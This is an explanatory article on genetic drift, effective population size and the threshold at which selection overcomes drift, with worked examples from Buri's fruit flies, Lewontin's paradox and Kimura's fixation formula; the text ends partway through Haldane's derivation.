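# Genetic drift, effective population size and the drift-barrier limit on selection

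## What is genetic drift?

Genetic drift is change in the frequency of heritable variants in a population caused by chance differences in survival and reproduction. Some organisms die young or leave no offspring through bad luck, while others leave more than their share, so the variants they carry become more or less common whether or not those variants helped them. Drift is one of four processes that change the genetic make-up of a population. The others are mutation, which creates new variants through copying errors; migration, which brings in variants from elsewhere; and natural selection, which makes a variant more common when it helps its carriers reproduce. Every real population is finite, so drift acts in all of them, on useful and harmful variants as well as neutral ones. This limits selection, because a variant whose advantage is too small relative to the effects of chance is hardly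 more likely to spread than one with no advantage.

### Terms, and a convention about N

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and an allele is one version of a gene. More loosely, an allele is any one of several heritable variants. The frequency of an allele, written p, is its share of all copies of that gene in the population. When p reaches 1, the allele has replaced every alternative, and biologists call it fixed. When p reaches 0, the population has lost the allele. In both cases, p stays the same until mutation or migration changes it.

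Fitness is reproductive success, which the population geneticists Crow and Kimura measured by the number of descendants in future generations. The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional advantage or disadvantage in fitness that an allele gives per generation. If s = 0.01, carriers of the allele leave on average 101 offspring for every 100 left by carriers of the rival allele. An allele with a negative s is harmful, and one with s = 0 is neutral. A neutral allele may still visibly change the organism, as long as it does not change the expected number of descendants.

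Haploid organisms, such as bacteria, carry one copy of each gene, while diploid organisms, such as humans and fruit flies, carry two. All formulas below describe a haploid population of N individuals, which has N copies of each gene. Textbooks usually give the diploid versions, which replace N with 2N, so 1/N here often appears there as 1/(2N).

### The Wright-Fisher model

The standard model of drift is the Wright-Fisher model, named after the American geneticist Sewall Wright and the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. It assumes that the population stays the same size, that generations do not overlap, and that every copy of the gene has the same chance of reproducing.

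1. Pick one of the N copies in the parental generation at random.
2. Put a duplicate of it into the next generation, and return the original to the pool.
3. Repeat until the next generation also has N copies.
4. Discard the parents and start again from the new generation.

Each parent goes back into the pool after it is copied, so one parent may leave several copies and another none. This variation in the number of copies is the only source of change in the model.

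Láruson and Reed (2021), in *Genetic Variation*, use the example of a population of ten copies, three of a black allele and seven of a white one. The probability of drawing three blacks and seven whites in one particular order is 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, and there are 120 possible orders, so the chance that the next generation also has exactly three black copies is about 26.7%. The frequency therefore changes roughly three times in four, although neither allele is better than the other. The chance that the black allele is lost in a single generation is 2.8%.

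Each draw yields the allele with probability p, so the variance of a single draw (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). The number of copies drawn in N independent draws has N times that variance, and dividing this count by N to get a frequency divides the variance by N². The change in frequency over one generation therefore has mean zero and variance p(1 − p)/N, so the frequency typically changes less in larger populations.

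These changes accumulate. While t is much smaller than N, the variance in allele frequency after t generations is about t × p(1 − p)/N (textbook chapter *The Population-Genetic Environment*, 2021), so a population twice as large takes twice as many generations to reach the same variance. In the Moran model, a common alternative in which generations overlap, one individual dies and one reproduces at each step. The results are much the same, except that drift is twice as fast per generation.

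In ordinary use, "drift" can mean movement in a predictable direction, as when a current carries a boat downstream. Genetic drift has no such direction, because the mean change in allele frequency is zero. Rogers (2024), in *Geographic Population Structure*, shows that the expected frequency of an allele under drift alone always stays at its starting value. If p is 0.3 today, the best forecast for any later generation is still 0.3, even though the actual frequency will almost certainly be different. A population geneticist who suspected a steady push in one direction would look for selection or a bias in copying.

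Wright used "steady drift" for directional changes, such as those that selection produces, and "random drift" for changes caused by accidents of sampling. "Drift" now has only the second meaning.

### Where repeated sampling leads

With no mutation or migration, the Wright-Fisher process always ends with one allele fixed, because an allele's frequency eventually reaches 0 or 1 and cannot change after that. The course notes *Lecture 9* derive the probability of fixation from symmetry. The whole population will eventually descend from just one of the N copies alive today, and if all the copies are neutral, each has the same chance, 1/N, of being that one. An allele present in i copies therefore has probability i/N of fixing, which is its current frequency, p. The same result follows from the zero average change in frequency under drift. The expected final frequency must equal p, and since the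 final frequency can only be 0 or 1, it must be 1 with probability p.

A new neutral mutation exists in one copy, so it fixes with probability 1/N. Most new mutations disappear almost at once. The chance that all N draws miss a single copy is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is close to 0.368 unless N is tiny. An advantage hardly helps at this stage. *The Population-Genetic Environment* gives the chance of immediate loss as 0.333 for a mutation with s = 0.1, a far larger benefit than biologists normally see in nature.

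If each of the N copies mutates to a new neutral variant with probability u per generation, the population produces N × u such variants each generation, and a fraction 1/N of them eventually fix. Neutral changes therefore replace one another at a rate of N × u × 1/N = u, the mutation rate. This rate does not depend on population size, because a larger population produces more new variants but each has a proportionally smaller chance of fixing.

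*How fast diversity falls.* Let H be the probability that two randomly drawn copies of a gene are different alleles; geneticists call it heterozygosity. Two copies in the new generation come from the same parental copy with probability 1/N, and then they must be identical. With probability 1 − 1/N they come from different parental copies, and then they differ with probability H, the value in the previous generation. So the new value is

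H′ = (1 − 1/N) × H,

and after t generations

Hₜ = (1 − 1/N)ᵗ × H₀.

Drift does not systematically favor any allele, but it reduces diversity by a fraction 1/N on average each generation.

The average time a new variant takes to fix is easiest to derive by working backwards in time. If a new variant eventually fixes, the whole later population descends from that single copy, so the average time to fixation is the average time it takes to trace N copies back to one common ancestor. When k lines of descent remain, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of lines, and each pair meets in a shared parent with probability 1/N per generation, so the expected wait until some pair meets is 2N/[k(k − 1)]. Since 1/[k(k − 1)] equals 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, the waits from k = N down to k = 2 add up to 2N × (1 − 1/N), or about 2N generations. The last two lines take an average of N generations to meet, about half of the total.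 This calculation ignores the possibility that several pairs meet in one generation, so it is rough when N is very small.

Kimura and Ohta (1969), in *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation of a Mutant Gene*, treated the same problem with diffusion equations, which approximate the jumps of an allele's frequency by a continuous random motion. They found that in diploids, a variant that reaches fixation takes 4N generations on average. They also covered the much more common case in which the variant dies out, which takes about 2 × ln N generations on average for a single new copy in a haploid population.

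Here are the results for a population of ten and a population of ten thousand.

| Neutral variants under drift alone | N = 10 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical one-generation change from p = 0.5 (standard deviation) | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| Chance that a new variant fixes (1/N) | 10% | 0.01% |
| Diversity lost per generation (1/N) | 10% | 0.01% |
| Generations until diversity halves | about 7 | about 6,930 |
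| Generations to fixation, if it happens (2N) | about 20 | about 20,000 |
| Generations to loss, if it does not (2 ln N) | about 5 | about 18 |

Drift still fixes new variants in the larger population, but slowly. Of every 10,000 new neutral variants, 9,999 disappear, typically within a few dozen generations. The remaining one takes about 20,000 generations to spread through the whole population, or half a million years at a human generation time of 25 years.

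### Buri's fruit flies

In 1956 the geneticist Peter Buri published an experiment that closely approximated the Wright-Fisher model with live animals. He used two alleles of an eye-colour gene in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, chosen so that he could tell from a fly's eyes which alleles it carried. His main series had 107 bottles, each with eight males and eight females. Every founding fly carried one copy of each allele, so both alleles began at a frequency of one half in each bottle. For 19 generations, he picked eight males and eight females at random from each bottle's offspring to start the next generation. Januario, Viol and Rabosky (2024), in *Sampling alleles, genetic drift and effective population size*, put the total at 212 bottles, which includes a second series.

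Sixteen diploid flies carry 32 copies of the gene. In generation 1 of Buri's experiment, the average heterozygosity within bottles was 0.514, close to the one half expected under random mating. By generation 19 it had fallen to 0.183, while the variance in allele frequency among bottles had risen from 0.006 to 0.170. Rogers's *Geographic Population Structure* shows that under drift, average heterozygosity within populations falls by exactly twice the variance that builds up between them, so heterozygosity plus twice the variance should stay constant. In Buri's data that sum is 0.526 in generation 1, 0.528 in generation 10 and 0.523 in generation 19.

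In many of the bottles, one allele disappeared. Buri's figures for heterozygosity and variance fit a model in which about half of the bottles had lost an allele by generation 19, with each allele equally likely to remain.

Heterozygosity fell faster in Buri's experiment than expected. With 32 copies, the formula predicts 0.28 in generation 19, well above what Buri found. Rogers (2024), in *How Drift Affects Heterozygosity*, gets a good match by replacing 32 with 18, which lowers the prediction to 0.18. Here 18 is the effective population size, the size of the idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. For Buri's second series, the effective population size is 23.

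Rogers chose these values to fit the data, so the match at generation 19 is not much of a test by itself. The shape of the curve is better evidence, because a single number describes the steady proportional loss of heterozygosity over all 19 generations. The growth in variance follows from the same number, but this is not a fully separate check because variance and heterozygosity are linked. The experiment could not show how much drift matters outside the laboratory, since Buri made his populations tiny on purpose.

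### Wright and Fisher

Wright and Fisher argued for decades about how much drift matters in evolution, though neither doubted that it exists. Kimura (1962) credits Fisher with the first quantitative treatment, in 1922, of how chance affects the survival of a new mutation. But Fisher thought that most natural populations, at ten thousand individuals or more, were too large for drift to have much effect. He saw evolution as a long, steady accumulation of small improvements under selection.

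Wright paid more attention to how species are divided up. In his "shifting balance" theory, a species consists of many small, partly isolated groups. Selection alone can leave a group stuck with a good combination of genes that isn't the best available, because every small change makes it worse. Drift can carry a small group through those worse states, after which selection can take it to a better combination. Wright therefore saw drift as an aid to adaptation as well as a source of noise. Fisher's side accused him of overstating the role of chance, and Wright's defenders replied that Fisher had misread him as rejecting selection almost entirely.

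Wright and Fisher both accepted the Wright-Fisher model, so it could not settle their disagreement. They differed on what value of N to use and on how often groups are small and isolated enough for Wright's mechanism to work. Ernst Mayr later developed a related idea, that small founding populations readily give rise to new species. Experiments testing it have had equivocal results at best.

In 1968, the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura shifted the argument to molecular evolution by proposing the neutral theory. It holds that most genetic changes that spread through whole populations are neutral mutations fixed by drift. The theory is compatible with Fisher's view of visible adaptations, because selection can produce a species' wings or eyes even if most of the differences in its DNA result from drift.

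## What is effective population size, and why is it smaller than the head count?

The effective population size, Ne, is the size of the ideal population that drifts as fast as the real one. For Buri's flies, that was a population with 18 gene copies. Ne equals the census size, N, the number of individuals, only if every individual has the same chance of being the parent of each offspring. Real populations rarely meet that condition, and the departures from it nearly always add drift, so Ne is usually smaller than N.

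### Variance, inbreeding and coalescent size

Drift has several effects, so "as much drift" can mean several things. Geneticists match the ideal population to the real one on one effect at a time.

- The variance effective size matches the scatter in allele frequency over one generation. In an ideal haploid population that variance is p(1 − p)/Ne, so Ne is p(1 − p) divided by the variance observed.
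- The inbreeding effective size matches the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene come from the same copy one generation earlier, which is 1/Ne in the ideal population.
- The coalescent effective size matches the average number of generations back to the common ancestor of two randomly chosen copies. In the ideal haploid population this is Ne generations.

The variance, inbreeding and coalescent effective sizes agree in a population of constant size without selection. They differ when population size changes. Suppose 1,000 haploid parents produce a next generation of only 10. Allele frequencies vary as they would in a random sample of 10, so the variance size is 10. But any two of those 10 offspring share a parent with probability 1/1,000, so the inbreeding size is 1,000. The coalescent size depends on the population's whole history. If the population had stayed at 1,000 for a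 long time before the crash, two of the offspring have a common ancestor about 1,000 generations back, so the coalescent size is also about 1,000. The variance size measures how strongly drift is changing allele frequencies now, while existing diversity reflects the coalescent size.

### Unequal sexes, changing numbers and unequal families

*Sex ratio.* In a sexual species, half of all genes in each generation come from fathers, however few fathers there are. Take one gene copy from each of two offspring. Both came from fathers with probability 1/4, and in that case from the same father with probability 1/Nm, where Nm is the number of breeding males. The same holds for mothers, with Nf breeding females. The chance that the two copies come from the same parent is therefore 1/(4Nm) + 1/(4Nf). Setting this equal to 1/Ne gives

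Ne = 4 × Nm × Nf / (Nm + Nf).

This formula counts diploid individuals, so the number of gene copies is twice as large. With 10 males and 1,000 females, Ne = 40,000/1,010, or about 39.6. Another 1,000 females would raise it only to 39.8, because Ne cannot exceed four times the number of the rarer sex.

*Fluctuating numbers.* Diversity shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/N) each generation, so over several generations the losses are roughly the sum of the 1/N values. The constant size that gives the same total loss over t generations satisfies

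1/Ne = (1/t) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/Nₜ),

which makes Ne the harmonic mean of the sizes. For nine generations of 1,000,000 and one of 10, the sum is 0.000009 + 0.1, a tenth of that is about 0.01, and Ne is about 100. The ordinary average is 900,001. The one generation of 10 accounts for more than 99.9% of the drift, and the later recovery in numbers doesn't bring back the alleles that disappeared.

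*Offspring number.* In a haploid population of constant size, the average individual leaves one offspring. Let V be the variance of that number. If a parent leaves k offspring, it contributes k(k − 1) ordered pairs that share a parent, and when the mean of k is 1, the average of k(k − 1) is exactly V. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs in total, so two random individuals share a parent with probability V/(N − 1), and

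Ne ≈ N/V.

Under Wright-Fisher sampling V is almost exactly 1, which gives back Ne = N. If instead one individual in ten leaves ten offspring and the rest leave none, V = 9, and a population of 1,000 drifts like one of 111. If every individual leaves exactly one offspring, V = 0 and there is no drift at all. (Diploids still drift in that case, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies each offspring receives.)

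In 1995 the geneticist Richard Frankham compiled 192 estimates of Ne/N for 102 species, most of them wild. They ranged from about one in a million for Pacific oysters to nearly 1 for humans. Estimates that included all three of these causes averaged 0.10 to 0.11. This roughly tenfold reduction is much smaller than the gap between Ne and the head count in the most abundant species.

### Selection on neighbouring genes

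Genes lie along chromosomes, so offspring inherit long stretches of DNA together. Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, gradually separates neighbouring variants. Until it does, selection on one variant also changes the frequency of others nearby. Biologists call this linked selection, and it takes two main forms.

One is hitchhiking. Suppose a strongly beneficial mutation arises close to a neutral site where some allele has frequency p. The mutation lands on a chromosome carrying that allele with probability p. If it then spreads through the whole population before recombination separates the two, the neutral allele goes to 1. Otherwise it goes to 0. The average change is zero and the variance is p(1 − p), with no N in the expression. Recombination usually lets some copies escape, so such a sweep moves the neutral allele only a fraction y of the way, with variance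 y² × p(1 − p). If sweeps near the site begin with probability r per generation, they add a variance of S × p(1 − p) per generation, where S = r × y². Adding ordinary sampling gives, for a haploid population,

1/Ne = 1/N + S.

Ne cannot exceed 1/S, however large N becomes. Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, calculates values of S between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ from selection estimates for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. The higher value would limit Ne to about 10 million.

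| Individuals (N) | Ne when S = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 909,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 9,100,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 9,990,000 |

The table holds S fixed, but a larger population also produces more beneficial mutations, so it should have more sweeps. The American geneticist John Gillespie built his argument on this point and named the randomness caused by hitchhiking "genetic draft". In Gillespie (2000), *The neutral theory in an infinite population*, draft causes neutral diversity to fall and harmful mutations to fix more often as population size increases. Past a certain size, sampling noise is already negligible, so the main effect of extra individuals is to add sweeps. How far real species follow this pattern depends on how fast the rate of sweeps rises with N, and Buffalo describes the evidence for that rise as equivocal.

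The other form is background selection. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and when selection removes one, it also removes the neutral variants on the same stretch of chromosome. The distant future population therefore descends from the minority of copies that carry few harmful mutations. In the standard formula, this multiplies Ne by e^(−U/L), where U is the number of new harmful mutations per diploid genome per generation and L is the average number of crossovers per genome per generation. With U = 1.6, the value Buffalo uses for fruit flies, background selection reduces Ne to 90% of its original value in a genome with 16 crossovers and to 37% in one with 1.6. Unlike hitchhiking, it reduces Ne by a fixed proportion, so Ne still rises in proportion to N.

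The best evidence for linked selection is that diversity in *D. melanogaster* is lower where recombination is rarer. A lower mutation rate in those regions could also explain this, but then *D. melanogaster* should also differ less from its sister species *D. simulans* there. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* notes that the differences between the two species hardly depend on recombination. In bacteria, which lack regular recombination, a single sweep can remove variation across an entire chromosome.

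*The Population-Genetic Environment* treats linkage as the main source of drift in very large populations, and estimates that Ne roughly doubles for every tenfold increase in N among single-celled species.

Draft differs from drift, though, because its changes tend to continue from one generation to the next. A linked allele that rose in frequency during a sweep will probably rise again, whereas a rise due to drift does not predict the next change. Gillespie (2000), in *Genetic drift in an infinite population*, concludes that the diffusion equations used for drift do not suit the rapid changes during sweeps. In the simulations in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, diversity first falls at the rate expected from sampling alone and then faster as draft takes hold, so no single Ne fits the whole curve. Background selection has a similar complication. Copies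 with harmful mutations persist for a while before selection removes them, so the shortage of ancestors builds up gradually as one looks further back. Santiago (2026), in *From IBD tracts to runs of homozygosity*, finds that an Ne that changes over the generations describes the effects of background selection better than a constant one.

### When one parent leaves a large share of the next generation

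A cod or an oyster can release millions of eggs, almost all of which die, so a few lucky parents may produce much of the next generation. Biologists call this sweepstakes reproduction. According to Buffalo, it can reduce Ne to between one hundredth and one millionth of N.

The formula N/V is harder to use here because V itself depends on N. In one common model, the chance that a parent has more than k offspring falls as k^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, and random deaths then bring the population back to N. *Inference of Multiple Mergers while Dating a Pathogen Phylogeny* explains that the variance of offspring number is infinite under this rule. In a real population no family can be larger than N, so V is finite and grows roughly as N^(2 − α). Ne therefore grows only as N^(α − 1). With α = 1.35, a billion fish would have an Ne on the order of 1,400, and ten times as many fish would have an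 Ne only a little more than twice that.

That value of α comes from Atlantic cod, whose females can live 25 years or more and become more fertile with age. *Sweepstakes reproductive success via pervasive and recurrent selective sweeps* compared cod DNA with the patterns random jackpots would produce. Rare variants fitted best at α = 1.35, but more common ones required values as low as 1.0. The paper's preferred explanation is repeated sweeps by beneficial mutations. A low Ne alone can't show whether the old females were lucky or fitter.

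In 2006 the geneticists Bjarki Eldon and John Wakeley modelled populations in which one parent occasionally replaces a fixed fraction of all individuals. A simple version shows why a single Ne is not enough. Compare two haploid populations:

1. Population A is an ordinary Wright-Fisher population of 100.
2. Population B is enormous, so ordinary sampling hardly matters. But in 4% of generations, the offspring of one randomly chosen parent replace half of the population.

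In B, two random individuals both descend from the lucky parent with probability 0.04 × ½ × ½ = 0.01, the same as the chance that two individuals share a parent in A. The variance in allele frequency is also the same, p(1 − p)/100. The variance and inbreeding versions of Ne are therefore 100 in both populations, and each population loses 1% of its diversity per generation on average.

The two populations still behave very differently. In A, an allele at a frequency of one half typically moves by about 0.05 each generation. In B, it stays at one half for an average of 24 generations out of 25, then jumps to 0.25 or 0.75. Lines of descent usually merge two at a time in A, while a jackpot in B merges about half of them at once.

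An allele with a 5% advantage and a starting frequency of 1% disappears from A about nine times in ten. In B, selection multiplies its frequency by about 3.4 in 25 generations. One jackpot happens in that time on average. While the allele is rare, the jackpot almost always goes to a rival and cuts the allele's frequency in half. The growth more than makes up for this loss, so the allele almost always takes over. Ricky Der, Charles Epstein and Joshua Plotkin showed in 2012 that a beneficial allele can be certain to fix in Eldon and Wakeley's model, although the model has plenty of drift.

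Skew doesn't always help selection. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026, *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*) model a population in which only the best performers among N juveniles breed, and performance is inherited quality plus luck. Letting fewer juveniles breed speeds up adaptation at first, but beyond a threshold, luck mostly decides who the top performers are, and adaptation slows down. The coalescent Ne in this model is far below N. Jackpots in population B are unrelated to quality and rare enough for selection to work between them, whereas their model imposes harsh selection on noisy performance in every generation. Predicting what selection can do in a skewed population therefore requires knowing how the skew arises, as well as Ne.

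### Typical values and how geneticists obtain them

The most direct way to estimate Ne is to track allele frequencies from one generation to the next and solve the variance formula for it. This works for small populations, or over very many generations. In large populations, the true changes over a few generations are so small that the error from examining only a sample of individuals hides them.

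Geneticists therefore usually estimate Ne from existing diversity. Two copies of a neutral stretch of DNA in a haploid population have a common ancestor about Ne generations ago. Both lines have since collected mutations at a rate of u per site per generation, so the expected diversity, the share of sites at which the copies differ, is 2 × Ne × u. In diploids, where the ancestor is about 2Ne generations back, it is 4 × Ne × u. Dividing measured diversity by 2u or 4u gives the coalescent Ne. For example, a vertebrate with a diversity of 0.001 and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ has an Ne of 25,000.

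*The Population-Genetic Environment* gives rough average diversities of 0.10 for bacteria and similar organisms, 0.05 for single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and 0.03 for invertebrates, with most vertebrates and land plants below 0.01. These diversities span only about a tenfold range, but mutation rates per generation are much lower in microbes. Dividing diversity by mutation rate therefore gives a much wider range of Ne, from about 10⁴ in some vertebrates to more than 10⁸ in many bacteria, with the highest estimates near 10⁹. The chapter also gives 10²¹ as a guess for the average number of individuals in a bacterial species.

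The chapter checks its claim about linkage against these figures. It assumes that a species with Ne = 10⁴ has 10⁶ individuals and that Ne grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, for each tenfold increase in N. This gives a bacterium with 10²¹ individuals an Ne of around 10¹⁰. If Ne instead doubles for each tenfold increase in N, which is the chapter's own figure, the result is about 3 × 10⁸. The estimates from diversity lie between the two, so the agreement is reasonable, but the test is weak because a small change in the assumed growth factor changes the result so much.

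These estimates have other uncertainties. Most of the microbial data come from pathogens, and hosts may limit a pathogen's numbers. Weak selection on supposedly neutral sites can inflate diversity three- or fourfold. The estimates also average over roughly the past Ne generations, which for a long-lived vertebrate can mean hundreds of thousands of years, so they may be a poor guide to the population today. Using them to explain mutation rates is partly circular, because they are calculated using mutation rates.

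### Lewontin's paradox

In 1974 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that genetic diversity varies far less between species than population size does. If neutral theory held and mutation rates were similar, the protein data of the time implied that humans, mice, fruit flies and horseshoe crabs all had population sizes within a factor of four of each other.

DNA sequencing has revealed a wider range of genetic diversity among species, but diversity still varies far less than population size. *Demography and Natural Selection Have Shaped Genetic Variation* cites a comparison of 167 species in which diversity runs from 0.01% in the lynx to 8.01% in a sea squirt, an 800-fold difference. Buffalo compared diversity with census size in 172 animal species and found that diversity spans about three orders of magnitude and population size about twelve. Neutral theory predicts that a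 tenfold larger population will have ten times the diversity, until diversity nears its maximum. After allowing for the shared ancestry of related species, Buffalo estimated an increase of only 7% to 29%.

The census sizes are crude estimates. Buffalo predicted population density from body size and multiplied it by the area of each species' range, which overestimates the lynx population about a hundredfold. But errors of that size are too small to explain the gap between census size and Ne. *Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin's paradox* gives the example of *Drosophila simulans*, which has more than 10¹⁴ flies and a diversity of about 0.01. At mutation rates of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, that diversity corresponds to an Ne of between 250,000 and 2.5 million.

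Linked selection seemed a natural explanation for Lewontin's paradox because it should remove more diversity in larger populations, but current models of it do not fit the data. In 2015 Corbett-Detig, Hartl and Sackton reported the expected pattern across 40 species, and *Lewontin’s Paradox Resolved?* (Roberts 2015), an accompanying article, described the result as a possible solution. A later re-analysis found that the reductions were far too small. Buffalo then made generous assumptions, that Ne would otherwise equal N and that every species experienced selection as strong as in *D. melanogaster*. Even so, linked selection began to matter only above about ten million individuals, and the predicted diversity was much too high for species with between ten thousand and ten million. Making selection ten times stronger improved the fit for these species but predicted too little diversity in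 the most abundant ones. Buffalo's calculation left out some forms of selection, such as selection that changes direction from season to season, so it does not rule out selection in general.

Linked selection explains differences in diversity better among close relatives. *Ubiquitous impact of natural selection on nucleotide diversity in 178 species* finds its effects throughout the primates, with stronger effects in species with larger Ne. Diversity varies 67-fold among primates and Ne varies 73-fold, and linked selection easily accounts for that small difference. But Lewontin's paradox concerns census sizes that differ by many orders of magnitude.

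Population history is now a strong candidate to explain much of the remaining gap. A crash removes diversity quickly, but recovery takes on the order of N generations. An insect with a billion individuals and ten generations a year would need about 100 million years of stable numbers to reach the diversity that neutral theory predicts. Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *How can we resolve Lewontin's Paradox?*, argue that many species are probably far from that equilibrium, and that selection and hitchhiking are unlikely to explain the gap without this effect. Sweepstakes reproduction explains low diversity in some marine species, but too few animals reproduce this way for it to explain the gap in general. *Beyond recombination* adds that species that rarely reproduce sexually may have low diversity despite large numbers, because a single sweep affects most of the genome.

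Some of the missing diversity may be a measurement error. Standard methods line up short pieces of DNA against a reference genome, and pieces that differ too much from it may fail to match and go uncounted. Roberts and Josephs (2025), in *k-mer-based diversity scales with population size proxies more than nucleotide diversity*, instead counted short DNA sequences (k-mers), which needs no reference. Across about a hundred plant species, this measure followed indicators of population size more closely than nucleotide diversity.

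No one has yet worked out how much each cause contributes. This is hard because population crashes and linked selection often leave similar patterns in DNA, so the same data can fit either explanation (Galtier 2024, *Half a Century of Controversy*).

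## How large must a fitness difference be before selection decides the outcome?

Selection determines a variant's fate when its fitness effect, s, is several times larger than 1/Ne, and chance determines it when s is much smaller than 1/Ne. In between, both matter, and the transition is gradual. The formulas below begin with the ideal haploid population, in which Ne equals N.

### Selection's push and drift's random step

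An allele at frequency p with advantage s makes up a share p(1 + s)/(1 + ps) of the next generation. For small s, its frequency therefore rises by about s × p(1 − p). The rise is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks when either allele is rare, because there are then few carriers to reproduce or few non-carriers to replace. The typical change due to drift is √(p(1 − p)/N), the square root of the variance derived earlier.

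With s = 0.001, p = 0.5 and N = 10,000, selection raises the allele's frequency by 0.00025 per generation, while the random step is about 0.005, twenty times as large. But selection pushes the same way every generation, so its total effect grows in proportion to the number of generations, t, whereas drift's steps partly cancel and their total grows only with √t. The two totals are equal after about 400 generations. Drift alone would take about 14,000 generations on average to fix one of two equally common alleles, so selection has plenty of time to decide the outcome.

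In a population of 100, drift typically changes the allele frequency by 0.05 per generation. Selection would need 40,000 generations to match drift's cumulative effect, but drift fixes one allele or the other in about 140.

The same comparison works for any s and N. Selection's total, t × s × p(1 − p), matches drift's, √(t × p(1 − p)/N), when

t = 1/(N × s² × p(1 − p)).

Drift takes on the order of N generations to fix or eliminate an allele. Within that time, selection's effect on the allele's frequency overtakes drift's if s is larger than 1/(N√(p(1 − p))), which is 2/N at p = 0.5. The argument is too rough for a factor of 2 to matter, so the threshold is s ≈ 1/N, or s ≈ 1/Ne in a real population.

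### Kimura's formula

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, replaced this rough comparison with a probability. Let u(p) be the chance that an allele now at frequency p eventually fixes. Next generation its frequency will be slightly different, and its chance of fixing will be slightly higher or lower. Averaged over all the possible changes, that chance must still equal u(p). For small changes, this condition becomes

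s × p(1 − p) × u′(p) + ½ × [p(1 − p)/N] × u″(p) = 0,

where u′ is the slope of u and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The first term comes from selection's average push and the second from drift's scatter. Both contain p(1 − p), which cancels, leaving u″ = −2Ns × u′. The slope is therefore proportional to e^(−2Nsp). An allele at frequency 0 can't fix and one at frequency 1 already has, so u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, which gives

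u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For a given starting frequency, only the product of N and s matters, a point that the University of Utah's *Adaptive fixations* (2024) emphasises. A new variant starts at p = 1/N, so its chance is

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

Kimura's own version is for diploids and has 4N in place of 2N.

For a helpful variant, the numerator of the fraction is the chance that a single copy's descendants would persist forever in a population with unlimited room, and the denominator is the chance that the descendants of N copies would. A single copy's descendants can persist forever only by first reaching N copies and then surviving from there. Dividing the numerator by the denominator therefore gives the chance that the variant reaches N copies, which means fixation in a population of N individuals.

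When s is negative, the numerator and denominator are both negative, so the fraction is still positive. The magnitude of the denominator grows exponentially with N, which is why large populations almost never fix clearly harmful variants.

The limits follow from the approximation e^(−x) ≈ 1 − x for small x.

- If N × s is close to zero, the numerator is about 2s and the denominator about 2Ns, so u ≈ 1/N, the neutral value.
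- If N × s is large and positive, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so u ≈ 2s for small s.
- If N × s is large and negative, u ≈ 2|s| × e^(−2N|s|), where |s| is the size of the disadvantage.

Here are the results for an advantage and a disadvantage of one in a thousand.

| Population size (N) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N × s, ignoring the sign | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a neutral variant fixes | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
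| Chance that the helpful variant fixes | 1.10% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Helpful, relative to neutral | 1.10 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Chance that the harmful variant fixes | 0.90% | 4 × 10⁻¹² | effectively zero |
| Harmful, relative to neutral | 0.90 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | effectively zero |

In the population of 100, selection raises or lowers a variant's chance of fixation by only about a tenth compared with a neutral variant. At 10,000, the same harmful variant fixes about four times for every hundred million times a neutral one does. The helpful variant's chance of fixation falls from 1.10% at N = 100 to 0.20% at N = 10,000, because a single copy must spread through a larger population, but its chance relative to a neutral variant rises.

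### A gradual threshold

For small s, a new variant is 2Ns/(1 − e^(−2Ns)) times as likely to fix as a neutral one. This ratio changes smoothly as s goes from negative to positive, with no abrupt change at s = 1/N.

| Size of s | Helpful, relative to neutral | Harmful, relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/N | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5/N | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 1/N | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| 2/N | 4.07 | 0.07 |
| 5/N | 10.0 | 0.0005 |

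A harmful variant right at the threshold still fixes almost a third as often as a neutral one. At five times the threshold, it fixes about once for every 2,200 neutral fixations. Because this change is gradual, researchers draw the line in different places. Crow, in *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution*, a paper from the early 1970s, called a gene neutral when |s| is much smaller than 1/Ne. Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, counted selection as dominant only when, in haploid terms, s is at least 4/Ne. These conventions describe the same curve, and the choice between them seldom matters because they differ by a few-fold at most and Ne is rarely known that precisely.

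Where Ne is smaller than N, the variant still starts as one copy in N, but drift is stronger. The chance becomes

u = (1 − e^(−2s × Ne/N)) / (1 − e^(−2Ne × s)).

A neutral variant still fixes with probability 1/N, but a clearly helpful one fixes with probability of only about 2s × Ne/N. In the earlier example of 1,000 individuals, where one in ten leaves ten offspring, Ne is 111. A variant with a 1% advantage has about a 0.25% chance of fixing in that population, compared with 2% if everyone had the same chance of reproducing. The formula assumes that drift changes a variant's frequency in many small steps, so it fails for species in which one parent occasionally replaces half the population.

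### Why most helpful variants disappear

Even in the population of a million, 99.8% of new variants with a 0.1% advantage die out. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reached this result in 1927, by a different route from Kimura's. The University of British Columbia's *Probabilistic Model* sets out his assumptions: each carrier leaves a random (Poisson) number of offspring, and the variant vanishes if, in some generation, every carrier fails to reproduce. If P is the chance that one copy's line survives forever, a line dies out only when the lines of all its offspring do. With an average of 1 + s offspring, this means

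1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P).

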